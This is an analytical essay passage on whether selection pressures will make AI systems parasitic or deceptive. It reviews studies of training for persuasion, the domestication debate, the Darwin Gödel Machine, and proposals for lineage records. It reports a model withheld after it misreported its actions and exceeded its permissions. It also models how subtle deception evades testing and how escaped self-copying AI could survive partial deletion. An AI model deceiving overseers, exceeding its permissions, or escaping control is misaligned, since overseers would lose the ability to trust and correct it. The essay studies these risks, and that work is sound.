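### Training a model to win customers

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had nobody to persuade, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train models to win an audience's approval. They had two small open-weight models, a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

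A model wrote two versions of a message for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the ones the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, GPT-4o checked messages from the original and trained models for harmful content, such as claims that misrepresented the product.

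The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had made the model no more persuasive.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Type of harm | Messages with the harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
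| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. These harms appeared even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

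The abstract's figures sound more dramatic than these. Its 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, while Llama's disinformation fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deception, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0 percent rise is for Llama with text feedback, where misrepresentation rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of pitches and the sales gain was 5.9 percentage points.

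The gains in persuasiveness were more consistent across tests than the harms. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 percent. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. The trained models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populism again increased on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

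Training on approval differs from selection among copies. El and Zou changed one model at a time and the competition was among its messages, so there was no population of models in which some left more successors than others. Such training therefore counts as transmission in the Price equation between one release and the next. It also requires a developer to decide to train for approval, whereas selection among copies requires only that customers leave and operators keep whichever system is earning money.

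The result still bears on the second premise, because the audience's preferences could act by either route. If people choose exaggerated pitches more often, a firm that compares several agents by sales will tend to keep the one that exaggerates, even if it trains none of them. El and Zou's data only partly support the link between exaggeration and sales. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became no more persuasive, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. In a test of 1,024 products, that is about nine pitches rising to about fifteen, so chance may account for some of the increase.

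### Users who copy more successful users

Individual users can also act as a market if they copy one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three language models and told it to play games either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models wrote their strategies in advance as code. After each set of games, every user met another at random and might copy that user's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50 percent if both had done equally well and rose to at most 73 percent even if the other had done much better.

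In one of the games, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and everyone receives an equal share. If all contribute, each player ends up with two units, and if nobody does, each ends up with one. But a player who contributes a unit gets back only half of it in a group of four, and about 3 percent of it in a group of 64, so an individual always ends up with more by keeping the unit.

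After 2,000 rounds of imitation with groups of 64, only 11 percent of users still gave the cooperative instruction. The groups' total earnings were 4 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. The most common choice, made by 65 percent of users, was GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction. When Willis and colleagues tested each model against copies of itself, groups made up mostly of selfishly instructed GPT-5.4 Minis had earned close to the least possible.

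Small groups did better than large ones. In groups of four, 40 percent of users still gave the cooperative instruction, and earnings were 65 percent of the way to the best result. Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and their members do well enough for others to copy them. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, small groups reached 91 percent and large groups 15 percent.

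The selfish assistants in these games served their own users well and harmed the users of other assistants. Whether such an assistant counts as a mutualist depends on whether the host is the individual user or the whole population of users. Willis and colleagues caution that the users in the games have no brand loyalty, pay nothing to switch and can see how well others are doing. They present the results as a sign of the direction in which imitation pushes, not as a forecast.

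Selection may also spread particular ways of using AI. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, compared people who let AI do most of a creative task with people who take its advice but do the work themselves. In their model, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person available. Learners typically fall short of that person's skill by an amount α, and their results vary with a spread β. Using AI reduces both α and β, and the reductions are largest when AI does most of the work.

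The conflict between individual and group arises because these two numbers affect the average learner and the best learner differently. With the probability distribution that Zhong and colleagues use, the average learner ends up at about −α + 0.58β relative to the person copied, while the best of 1,000 learners ends up at about −α + 7.5β. In one of their examples, letting AI do the work halves both α and β, while taking its advice cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent. If α starts at 5 and β at 1, the average learner ends up 2.2 below the person copied when AI does the work and 3.5 below when it only gives advice. But the best learner, from whom the next generation will learn, ends up 1.2 above in the first case and 3.1 above in the second.

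People who compare themselves with others see the difference in typical skill, so letting AI do the work spreads. Over time, though, skills grow more slowly than if people had used AI only for advice. In the simulations, the advice-only habit prevailed only when people learned almost entirely from members of their own group, which gave groups with this habit time to pull ahead before the other habit reached them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support. The model also assumes the loss of variety, so the simulations are not evidence that AI use causes it.

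### Whether markets reward safety

Competition can also favour products that treat people well. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines investigate accidents and publish their safety records because passengers care about both. A serious failure can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

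Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. It became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although some early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. They conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, provided that consumer preferences, regulation and liability law favor safety.

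The two examples support different parts of that conclusion. Air passengers suffer directly from an unsafe flight, and the public learns about crashes and which airline was involved. Customers therefore have the motive and the information to punish a careless airline, although regulators also contributed to aviation's record. Few households choose their electricity by the safety of the reactor, so the nuclear case is better evidence of what regulators can do than of what buyers will do unprompted.

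Boudry and Friederich recognise that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can fail or be misused in a great many. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than they understand the inside of a language model.

Boudry and Friederich answer that AI systems with many uses will face many tests, each of which weeds out some bad behaviour. On opacity, they reply that people bred crops and animals successfully for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. That reply is convincing for traits a breeder can see. A farmer does not need genetics to notice that a dog bites, but a subtle slant in an assistant's advice is much harder to notice.

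The share of errors that buyers need to notice depends on the size of the fine for each error. One of Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets fined every error and the other fined none. They suggest testing a market that prices both accuracy and tokens, and their figures allow a rough calculation of how it would work. Suppose that market charges an agent one unit per token and fines it 500 units for each error that someone notices. Suppose also that a careful agent uses 443 tokens and is wrong 6 percent of the time, while a terse one uses 160 tokens and is wrong 90 percent of the time, which were the final averages in the two original markets.

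The careful agent spends 283 more on tokens per answer. If buyers notice a share *q* of errors, it saves 500 × (0.90 − 0.06) × *q*, or 420*q*, in fines. The savings exceed the extra token cost only if *q* is above 283/420, or about two thirds. If the fine were 5,000, buyers would need to notice only about 7 percent of errors. Larger fines can therefore make up for rare detection, unless detection is so rare that firms can ignore it.

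By this standard, some uses of AI are well protected. A programmer can find at least the ordinary bugs in a piece of code by running it. Buyers can also learn from experience. One of El and Zou's trained models described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers could not find out, but real ones would see the case when it arrived, and some would send it back. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabrication in this way.

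Some services, such as medical treatment and car repairs, are hard to judge even after the customer has used them. Economists call these credence goods. Someone who follows an assistant's advice on a pension or a lawsuit may never learn how better advice would have turned out. Customers can still judge whether the assistant was quick, cheap and pleasant, so they will select for those traits. Honesty and accuracy will then become more or less common depending on how they correlate with those traits.

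Checking also helps little when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A firm may know that its sales agent exaggerates and keep it for that reason. El and Zou point out that US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, but that companies may be held responsible for such harms only when a court finds them liable. The provider of a model can intervene earlier. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training it to sell products or attract attention on social media.

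## Selection with and without a breeder

The third premise is that selection shapes the traits of AI systems more than deliberate redesign does. But people can also use selection to get the traits they want. A company that tests ten versions of an agent and releases the gentlest gets the kind of agent it wanted without redesigning anything. Critics of the evolutionary argument think that most selection among AI systems works this way, and is more like dog breeding than the natural selection that produced liver flukes. If they are right, selection could be very strong and still give AI systems whatever traits people choose.

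### Three meanings of "blind"

Much of the dispute turns on the word "blind", which writers apply to natural selection in at least three senses:

- Variation is undirected: new variants arise without anyone foreseeing their use.
- Copying is unchosen: nobody decides which variants leave the most copies.
- Individuals are unaware: they do not know that they are under selection.

All three hold for wild bacteria, which makes it easy to mistake them for one idea. In other populations they come apart.

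| | Does anyone design the variants? | Does anyone choose which ones to copy? | Do the individuals know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild bacteria | No | No | No |
| Pedigree dogs | No | Yes, the breeder | No |
| Computer worms | Yes, a programmer | No | No |
| A company's AI models | Largely, the company | Yes, the company and its customers | Perhaps |
| Escaped AI systems that rewrite themselves | Perhaps the systems themselves | No human does | Perhaps |

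A dog breeder does not control which mutations occur, but can produce short-legged dogs by breeding the shortest-legged puppies from each litter. The reverse is true of computer worms. A programmer writes each one on purpose, but nobody chooses which ones keep spreading. Those are the worms that security software fails to catch.

Whether variation is directed mainly affects how fast a population changes and in how large steps. Who chooses what to copy affects the direction of change, and Boudry and Friederich consider this more important. Awareness of being selected also matters, because an AI system, unlike a show dog, might work out what its developers are looking for and behave accordingly during tests.

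Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder sets out to change a breed, from "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Much of the copying of AI systems is probably unconscious in this sense. An operator who keeps the agent that earns the most is choosing that agent without deciding what agents in general will be like in five years.

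### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but argue that these are minimum conditions, which very different processes satisfy. They compare such processes using Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which gives each population a position on several scales. One is how faithful the copying is. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually cause small changes in success, so that a population can improve step by step.

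Populations that score high on all these scales are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. An empire can outgrow its rivals because of its own strengths, but it has no clear offspring. Most computer viruses have plenty of offspring but do not mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on.

To Boudry and Friederich, AI systems seem a marginal case of natural selection, partly because of where their variation comes from. Animal and plant cells make at most about one lasting copying error per ten billion letters of DNA in a generation, and those errors supply the variation that selection acts on. Computers can copy a file perfectly, so almost all variation among AI systems has to come from someone changing them. Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for not saying whether the important changes will be accidental or designed. In the Hugging Face family trees,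 sibling models tend to depart from their parent in the same direction, which suggests that the changes are designed.

Directed variation makes evolution less Darwinian because selection then explains less of how well a design works. Nobody planned the eye, so its suitability for seeing has to come from a long series of small changes that selection kept. Aircraft makers learned partly by trial and error, but they also understood some physics and could make a large change because they expected it to work. Knowing what engineers know and want therefore helps predict the next aircraft.

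Boudry and Friederich's other reason is that developers share improvements across lineages. In the simplest Darwinian case, offspring inherit only from their parents, so lineages that split stay separate. An AI company, however, can take an idea from a competitor, and this can separate traits that would otherwise have spread together. Suppose one company's model wins customers because it is fast, and it also happens to flatter them. If rivals can copy the speed alone, the company loses its advantage, and the speed no longer helps the flattery spread.

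Boudry and Friederich's own example of bacteria shows a limit to that argument. Bacteria often pass genes to unrelated bacteria, yet they evolve antibiotic resistance by natural selection, and sharing genes helps it spread. Selection then acts more on the gene than on the bacterium. Similarly, a training technique that makes models more persuasive could spread to every company without any company gaining market share. Sharing weakens selection among whole model families, which was already weak because there are so few of them, but it may strengthen selection among techniques and prompts.

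### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich rely most on a comparison with domesticated animals. By the usual criterion, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, since the great majority choose their own mates. A domesticated population that escapes human control and breeds on its own has "gone feral".

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. They vary, their temperament is partly heritable, and some leave more puppies than others. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least do not breed from them, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, Hendrycks relies on Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding. But Hendrycks's prediction that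 these systems will become selfish depends on a narrower sense that excludes breeding. Hendrycks had set this distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs with or without a breeder, but think the traits that result depend crucially on whether there is one.

The flattery example shows how both can be right about their own question. When the flattering half of the agents left 1.2 copies each and the blunt half 0.8, the selection term was 0.04. If a developer reverses those numbers by copying the blunt agents more, the term becomes −0.04. Selection is as strong as before, but flattery now declines. A sceptic could accept the third premise, that selection outweighs redesign, and still deny that selection will produce anything like a parasite.

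When they wrote their paper, Boudry and Friederich judged that AI systems were thoroughly domesticated. People decided what to build, release and withdraw, and they had reasons to weed out deceitful systems. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself with small changes. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

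Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight over the factory that builds their successors. They add that even escape would not guarantee copying without deliberate choice, since sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors.

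### Selfish genes and selfish agents

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, regardless of intent. A lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes, because the mother is soon ready to mate again, even if it has no such aim. Hendrycks says an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, also counts AI systems as selfish when they help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors.

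Hendrycks argues that such behaviour will spread because it gives agents more options. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable. Hendrycks expects the rival's agent to do better in general. This holds only if the agent judges the risks well and the penalties are small or unlikely enough. A firm that faces large fines may do better with an agent that never breaks the law.

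Boudry and Friederich object that the word "selfish" covers two different things. Biologists call genes selfish, as a metaphor, because the genes that persist are those whose effects lead to more copies of them. A cocker spaniel's genes are selfish in this sense, because people like floppy ears and so breed more cocker spaniels. Describing the genes as manipulating dog lovers adds nothing to that explanation, and it does not make the spaniel a selfish animal. Boudry and Friederich define a selfish *agent* as one whose unconditional goals include its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction.

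A commenter on the forum post *AI and Evolution* makes a related objection to Hendrycks. Parents may care for a child for the child's own sake, and their genes spread as a result. Their care is psychologically altruistic but selfish in the evolutionary sense. An AI system could likewise be wholly devoted to its users and spread because of that devotion.

These objections defeat the inference that AI systems will crave power because they are under selection, but they are weaker against the comparison with parasites. A liver fluke counts as a parasite because it harms the cattle it infects, even though it is not a selfish agent either. The comparison depends on whether the traits that lead people to copy an AI system also harm the people who rely on it, and a system with no goals of its own could have such traits.

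Breeding does not rule out harm to users, because the breeder and the user may be different people. Tobacco companies benefited from designing cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, but smokers were harmed. Boudry uses this example to show that such harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. That is correct, but the example also shows that a fully domesticated product can be parasitic on its users. Dogs are a reassuring example largely because the people who choose them usually live with them too.

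### The exchange in *PNAS*

On 20 April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they write that two kinds of scenario need separate treatment. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Selection arises this way in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs.

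They argue that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple things, so high intelligence isn't necessary. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without a brain.

Since breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral populations, the two camps agree about more than their titles suggest. Boudry answered in a letter to *PNAS* called *Domesticated, not feral*, which accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defended the warning on 2 July. Boudry set out the objections at greater length in *Are the Brooms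 Multiplying Yet?*, a version of the essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and responded to the reply in *What Does AI Want?*

### Many selectors or none

Müller and colleagues think that Boudry and Friederich imagine a central authority that controls copying. But anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model or an agent template, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for docility, a platform that uses its model may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may select for offensive capability.

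Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central programme is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the dog breeds and crops of the Middle Ages through their own choices, often without thinking of the breed at all. Because they wanted different things, they produced sheepdogs, lapdogs and hounds. On this view, a variety of selectors makes it less likely that every AI lineage will converge on the same dangerous character.

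Variety among selectors protects against a trait they disagree about, but not against one that helps a system with all of them. One user may want an agent for bookkeeping and another may want one for writing advertisements, but both will tend to keep an agent that seems to have done its job. Hendrycks says many AI lineages might independently evolve traits such as merely appearing useful, as many animal lineages evolved eyes. If neither user can check the work thoroughly, agents that conceal their failures could spread in both bookkeeping and advertising, although nobody wants them.

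This is still breeder selection, because people are choosing for their own reasons. But a breeder's control depends on which traits the breeder can observe, as well as on who decides what to copy. The disagreement about whether today's open-weight models have many selectors or none matters less than it seems, because selectors can produce a result that none of them selected for.

### Who selects in the Darwin Gödel Machine

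Müller and colleagues say that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

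Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a program and a language model with fixed weights. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores have a better chance, and so do agents with few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
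3. The new agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and the system discards it otherwise.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which tests fixing faults in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse. Zhang and colleagues kept weaker agents because some turned out to be ancestors of much better ones.

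Boudry points out that people chose the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine and so decided what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. People therefore control which agents are copied, as they do with maize. But the agents deliberately design their own successors using evidence about their own faults, which no plant or animal does. This combination of breeding and deliberate design makes the system less like ordinary biology, but not much more like an ecosystem.

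Under one of its rules, an agent that loses the ability to edit code leaves no descendants, which does resemble what would happen in an ecosystem. The researchers set this rule, but self-copying programs would be selected the same way without it, because those that stopped copying would disappear.

Later systems give agents more control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search with a measure for a whole clade (an ancestor and its descendants). Both developments can make variation more effective, but this is still breeding as long as people set the tests and run the archive. Breeding would end only if agents could change what counts as success, or make copies that keep running after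 the researchers have rejected them.

### Breeding for intelligence

Animal breeders have mostly selected for traits such as coat colour or milk yield, which don't affect whether the farmer can control the animal, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Müller and colleagues regard this difference as the main weakness of the comparison with domestication, because humans control animals largely by being more intelligent than them. Thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control, but breeding AI systems for intelligence might have the opposite effect, even while people choose every parent.

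Boudry uses chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to switch off. Boudry concludes that a drive to dominate does not come with cognitive ability. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a system can be capable without being disobedient. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a chess program's skill is useless outside chess. An agent that can write software, understand people and work alone for hours has skills that would help it evade control if it ever tried. The algebra of correlated traits applies here as it did to accuracy and token use. Selection for capability will reduce controllability if more capable variants tend to be less controllable,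 and the size of the reduction depends on how strong that tendency is.

Evidence from recent models is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke restrictions less often overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the findings suggested that it could be harder to monitor. Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. These concerned whether it stayed within its permissions and how it reported its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). The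 model had not failed as a product. Gangwar wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people had expected a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help.

The episode supports both sides. A developer found a deceptive variant and refused to let it spread, at some commercial cost, which is what Boudry and Friederich say breeders do. But the variant arose even though the company did not want it, and it seems to have been both more capable and harder to control. One model cannot establish how often those two traits occur together, and the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is partly evidence against a link.

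A company can also cull only its own models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. Another developer with lower standards could have released a similar model. Shelving a model also may not end its lineage, since its data and methods may contribute to the next one.

### Selection for what the tests miss

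Müller and colleagues also argue that testing becomes less reliable as systems become more complex. They call the tests "phenotypic" because testers observe what a system does without understanding what inside it produces the behaviour. Such tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90 percent chance of missing it. At a million uses a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

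Boudry answers that dog breeders always worked this way too. But dogs differ from one another, so a vicious streak that a breeder overlooks in one puppy is limited to that dog and some of its descendants. Every running copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault that the developer overlooks is in all of them from the first day.

Culling has a further effect, which a small calculation makes clearer. Suppose that developers catch and discard a share *d* of deceptive variants in each generation. Those that escape notice leave 1 + *s* copies for every copy that an honest variant leaves, because their users think they are doing better than they are. If honest variants always pass, the fitness of deceptive variants relative to honest ones is

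(1 − d) × (1 + s)

Deception spreads only if *d* is below *s*/(1 + *s*). When deception brings 10 percent more copies, developers need to catch only a little over 9 percent of deceptive variants to make it decline. When it doubles the number of copies, they need to catch slightly more than half. Breeding can therefore work with poor tests, which supports Boudry and Friederich.

Some deceptive variants are easier to catch than others. Suppose developers detect crude deception half the time and subtle deception 5 percent of the time, and that both bring 10 percent more copies than honest variants get. Crude deception then has a relative fitness of 0.55, and subtle deception 1.045. Crude deception soon disappears and tests show fewer and fewer problems, while subtle deception slowly spreads. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over generations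 without provoking developers to select against it. It could build up in this way, though how often subtle deception occurs and how much it helps are unknown.

Boudry's more basic objection is that language models do not really deceive. A moth whose wings resemble an owl's eyes deceives birds in the biological sense, because fooling birds helps the genes for those wings spread. Boudry says a deployed language model is different, since its future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's other claim, that deceptive models lose fitness because companies retrain or replace them. If companies discard models for deceiving, then copying does depend on whether a model deceives, or at least on whether it gets caught. Copying would also depend on successful deception if operators kept agents that hid their mistakes and replaced agents that admitted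 them. Whether operators do this depends on firms and their customers, not on how deception is defined.

### Incomplete eradication

If AI systems ever reproduced without permission, people would try to delete them. Müller and colleagues warn that unless such attempts are completely effective, they select for systems that can survive them, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks feral AI systems would probably be very hard to eliminate.

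Suppose that each escaped program replaces itself with three copies every generation and that defenders delete 80 percent of the copies. Each program then leaves 0.6 survivors on average, and the population shrinks. Now suppose that there are a million of these programs, plus ten of a variant that defenders delete only 60 percent of the time. Each of the ten leaves 1.2 survivors on average. After 20 generations, about 37 of the original kind and 380 of the variant would remain. The total would have fallen from a million to a few hundred, but it would now be rising. If the defenders had deleted nothing, both kinds would have tripled every generation, and the variant's share of the population would not have changed.

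Deletion does not have to be perfect to eliminate a population. With the same numbers but without the ten unusual programs, the population would have died out within about 30 generations, even though one copy in five escaped each time. Health workers likewise eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Incomplete control fails when a variant that can evade it already exists or appears before the population is gone, so acting early against a small population is much more likely to work than acting late against a large and varied one.

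Boudry expects a lasting arms race rather than a catastrophe, based on the history of computer viruses. Attackers sometimes gain a temporary advantage, but defenders have always caught up, and in future well-behaved AI systems would help them. Boudry adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The history of computer viruses is encouraging about defenders, but it is weak evidence about evolution because most computer viruses do not mutate, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note. Programmers write the new ones, so that arms race has mostly been between two groups of people.

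Escaped systems would also begin with whatever character people had given them. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. How long such traits would last among AI systems depends on how quickly the systems varied and on whether docile systems were copied less.

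Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, though not as a result of evolution. For this to become ecosystem selection, the copies would also need to keep running, differ in heritable ways and compete over many generations.

### Measuring the difference

Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how far to go beyond that. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and argue that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that people keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry objects that precaution also does harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to greater use of fossil fuels and many deaths from air pollution.

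Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS* of 10 July, make a more practical complaint. Regulators cannot act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem scenarios unless they can tell which one they are looking at. Rana and Singh propose assessing five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

- whether it can start new copies of itself without a person's help
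- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models
- whether rewards, markets, user engagement or attempts to evade control make some variants more successful than others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for instance through a browser or by renting computers

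An ordinary customer-service agent could have four of the five properties. Its prompt persists, staff or software revise it, the company keeps the versions that perform well, and the agent can send emails and issue refunds. It cannot start new copies of itself, which separates it from a feral system. Boudry and Friederich use the same property to define domestication. The other four are still worth recording because they indicate how quickly a population could evolve if people lost control of copying.

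Rana and Singh also want developers to meet fixed conditions before release. Agents should not be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, and developers should be able to revoke any variant and show that it will shut down when told to. These conditions are mostly prohibitions and don't set a numerical limit on evolvability.

Their proposal for lineage records comes closer to measurement. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep a history of each system's prompts, memories, tools, merges and settings. Combined with figures on usage and behaviour, this history would provide the data needed to apply the Price equation and would show whether the versions that spread were those their developers meant to favour.

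## What individual planning changes

Lewontin's three conditions apply whether or not a thing can think. Suppose two kinds of customer-service agent both plan ahead, one to settle complaints quickly and the other to bill for extra work. If customers drop the second kind more often, the first kind becomes more common, just as the faster-replicating RNA did in Spiegelman's experiment.

Selection can occur without anyone knowing about it. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents the payment rule, and selection still changed the population. Selection can also occur when copying is a deliberate choice. When people can see how well others are doing and copy the most successful, the result can be "very similar to natural selection", according to *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025).

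The fourth premise, that selection works whether or not the individual systems plan, is true in this minimal sense. But that isn't enough for the argument, because findings about creatures without foresight could mislead us about planners even if selection acts on both. Planning can change where new behaviour comes from and what the people who copy the systems see. It also lets a system do things its lineage has never done, and might let systems agree to stop competing.

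### Directed variation and inherited learning

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adjust when its surroundings change. Individuals choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everybody. In one state only those who chose *a* have offspring, *m* each, and in the other only those who chose *b* do. The state that favours *a* occurs with probability *p*. A lineage inherits a fraction *f*, the share of its members that choose *a*, and its expected growth per generation (in logarithms) is

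log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is largest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage whose members all chose the action suited to the more likely state would grow faster in most generations but die out the first time the other state occurred. Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by the growth it loses when *f* differs from *p*. For small differences, the loss rises with the square of the difference.

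In the example, *p* changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed, so the population adjusts only as the better lineage displaces the worse. Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the worse lineage also learn and pass on what they learned, closing 10 percent of the remaining gap to the best behaviour each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, members of the worse lineage first generate one or more variants of themselves, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

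| Mechanism | Generations to cut the loss to 10% | Generations to cut it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts out very rare and has to grow, a wait that learners avoid. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. If nobody had the new behaviour at the start, the population would never adjust, because the model has no mutation.

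With these numbers, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run than evolution without learning only if each generation learns enough to close more than about 8 percent of the gap. Slower learners improve enough to avoid being displaced but remain worse than the lineage that was right from the start, so the last part of the adjustment takes longer than it would have without learning.

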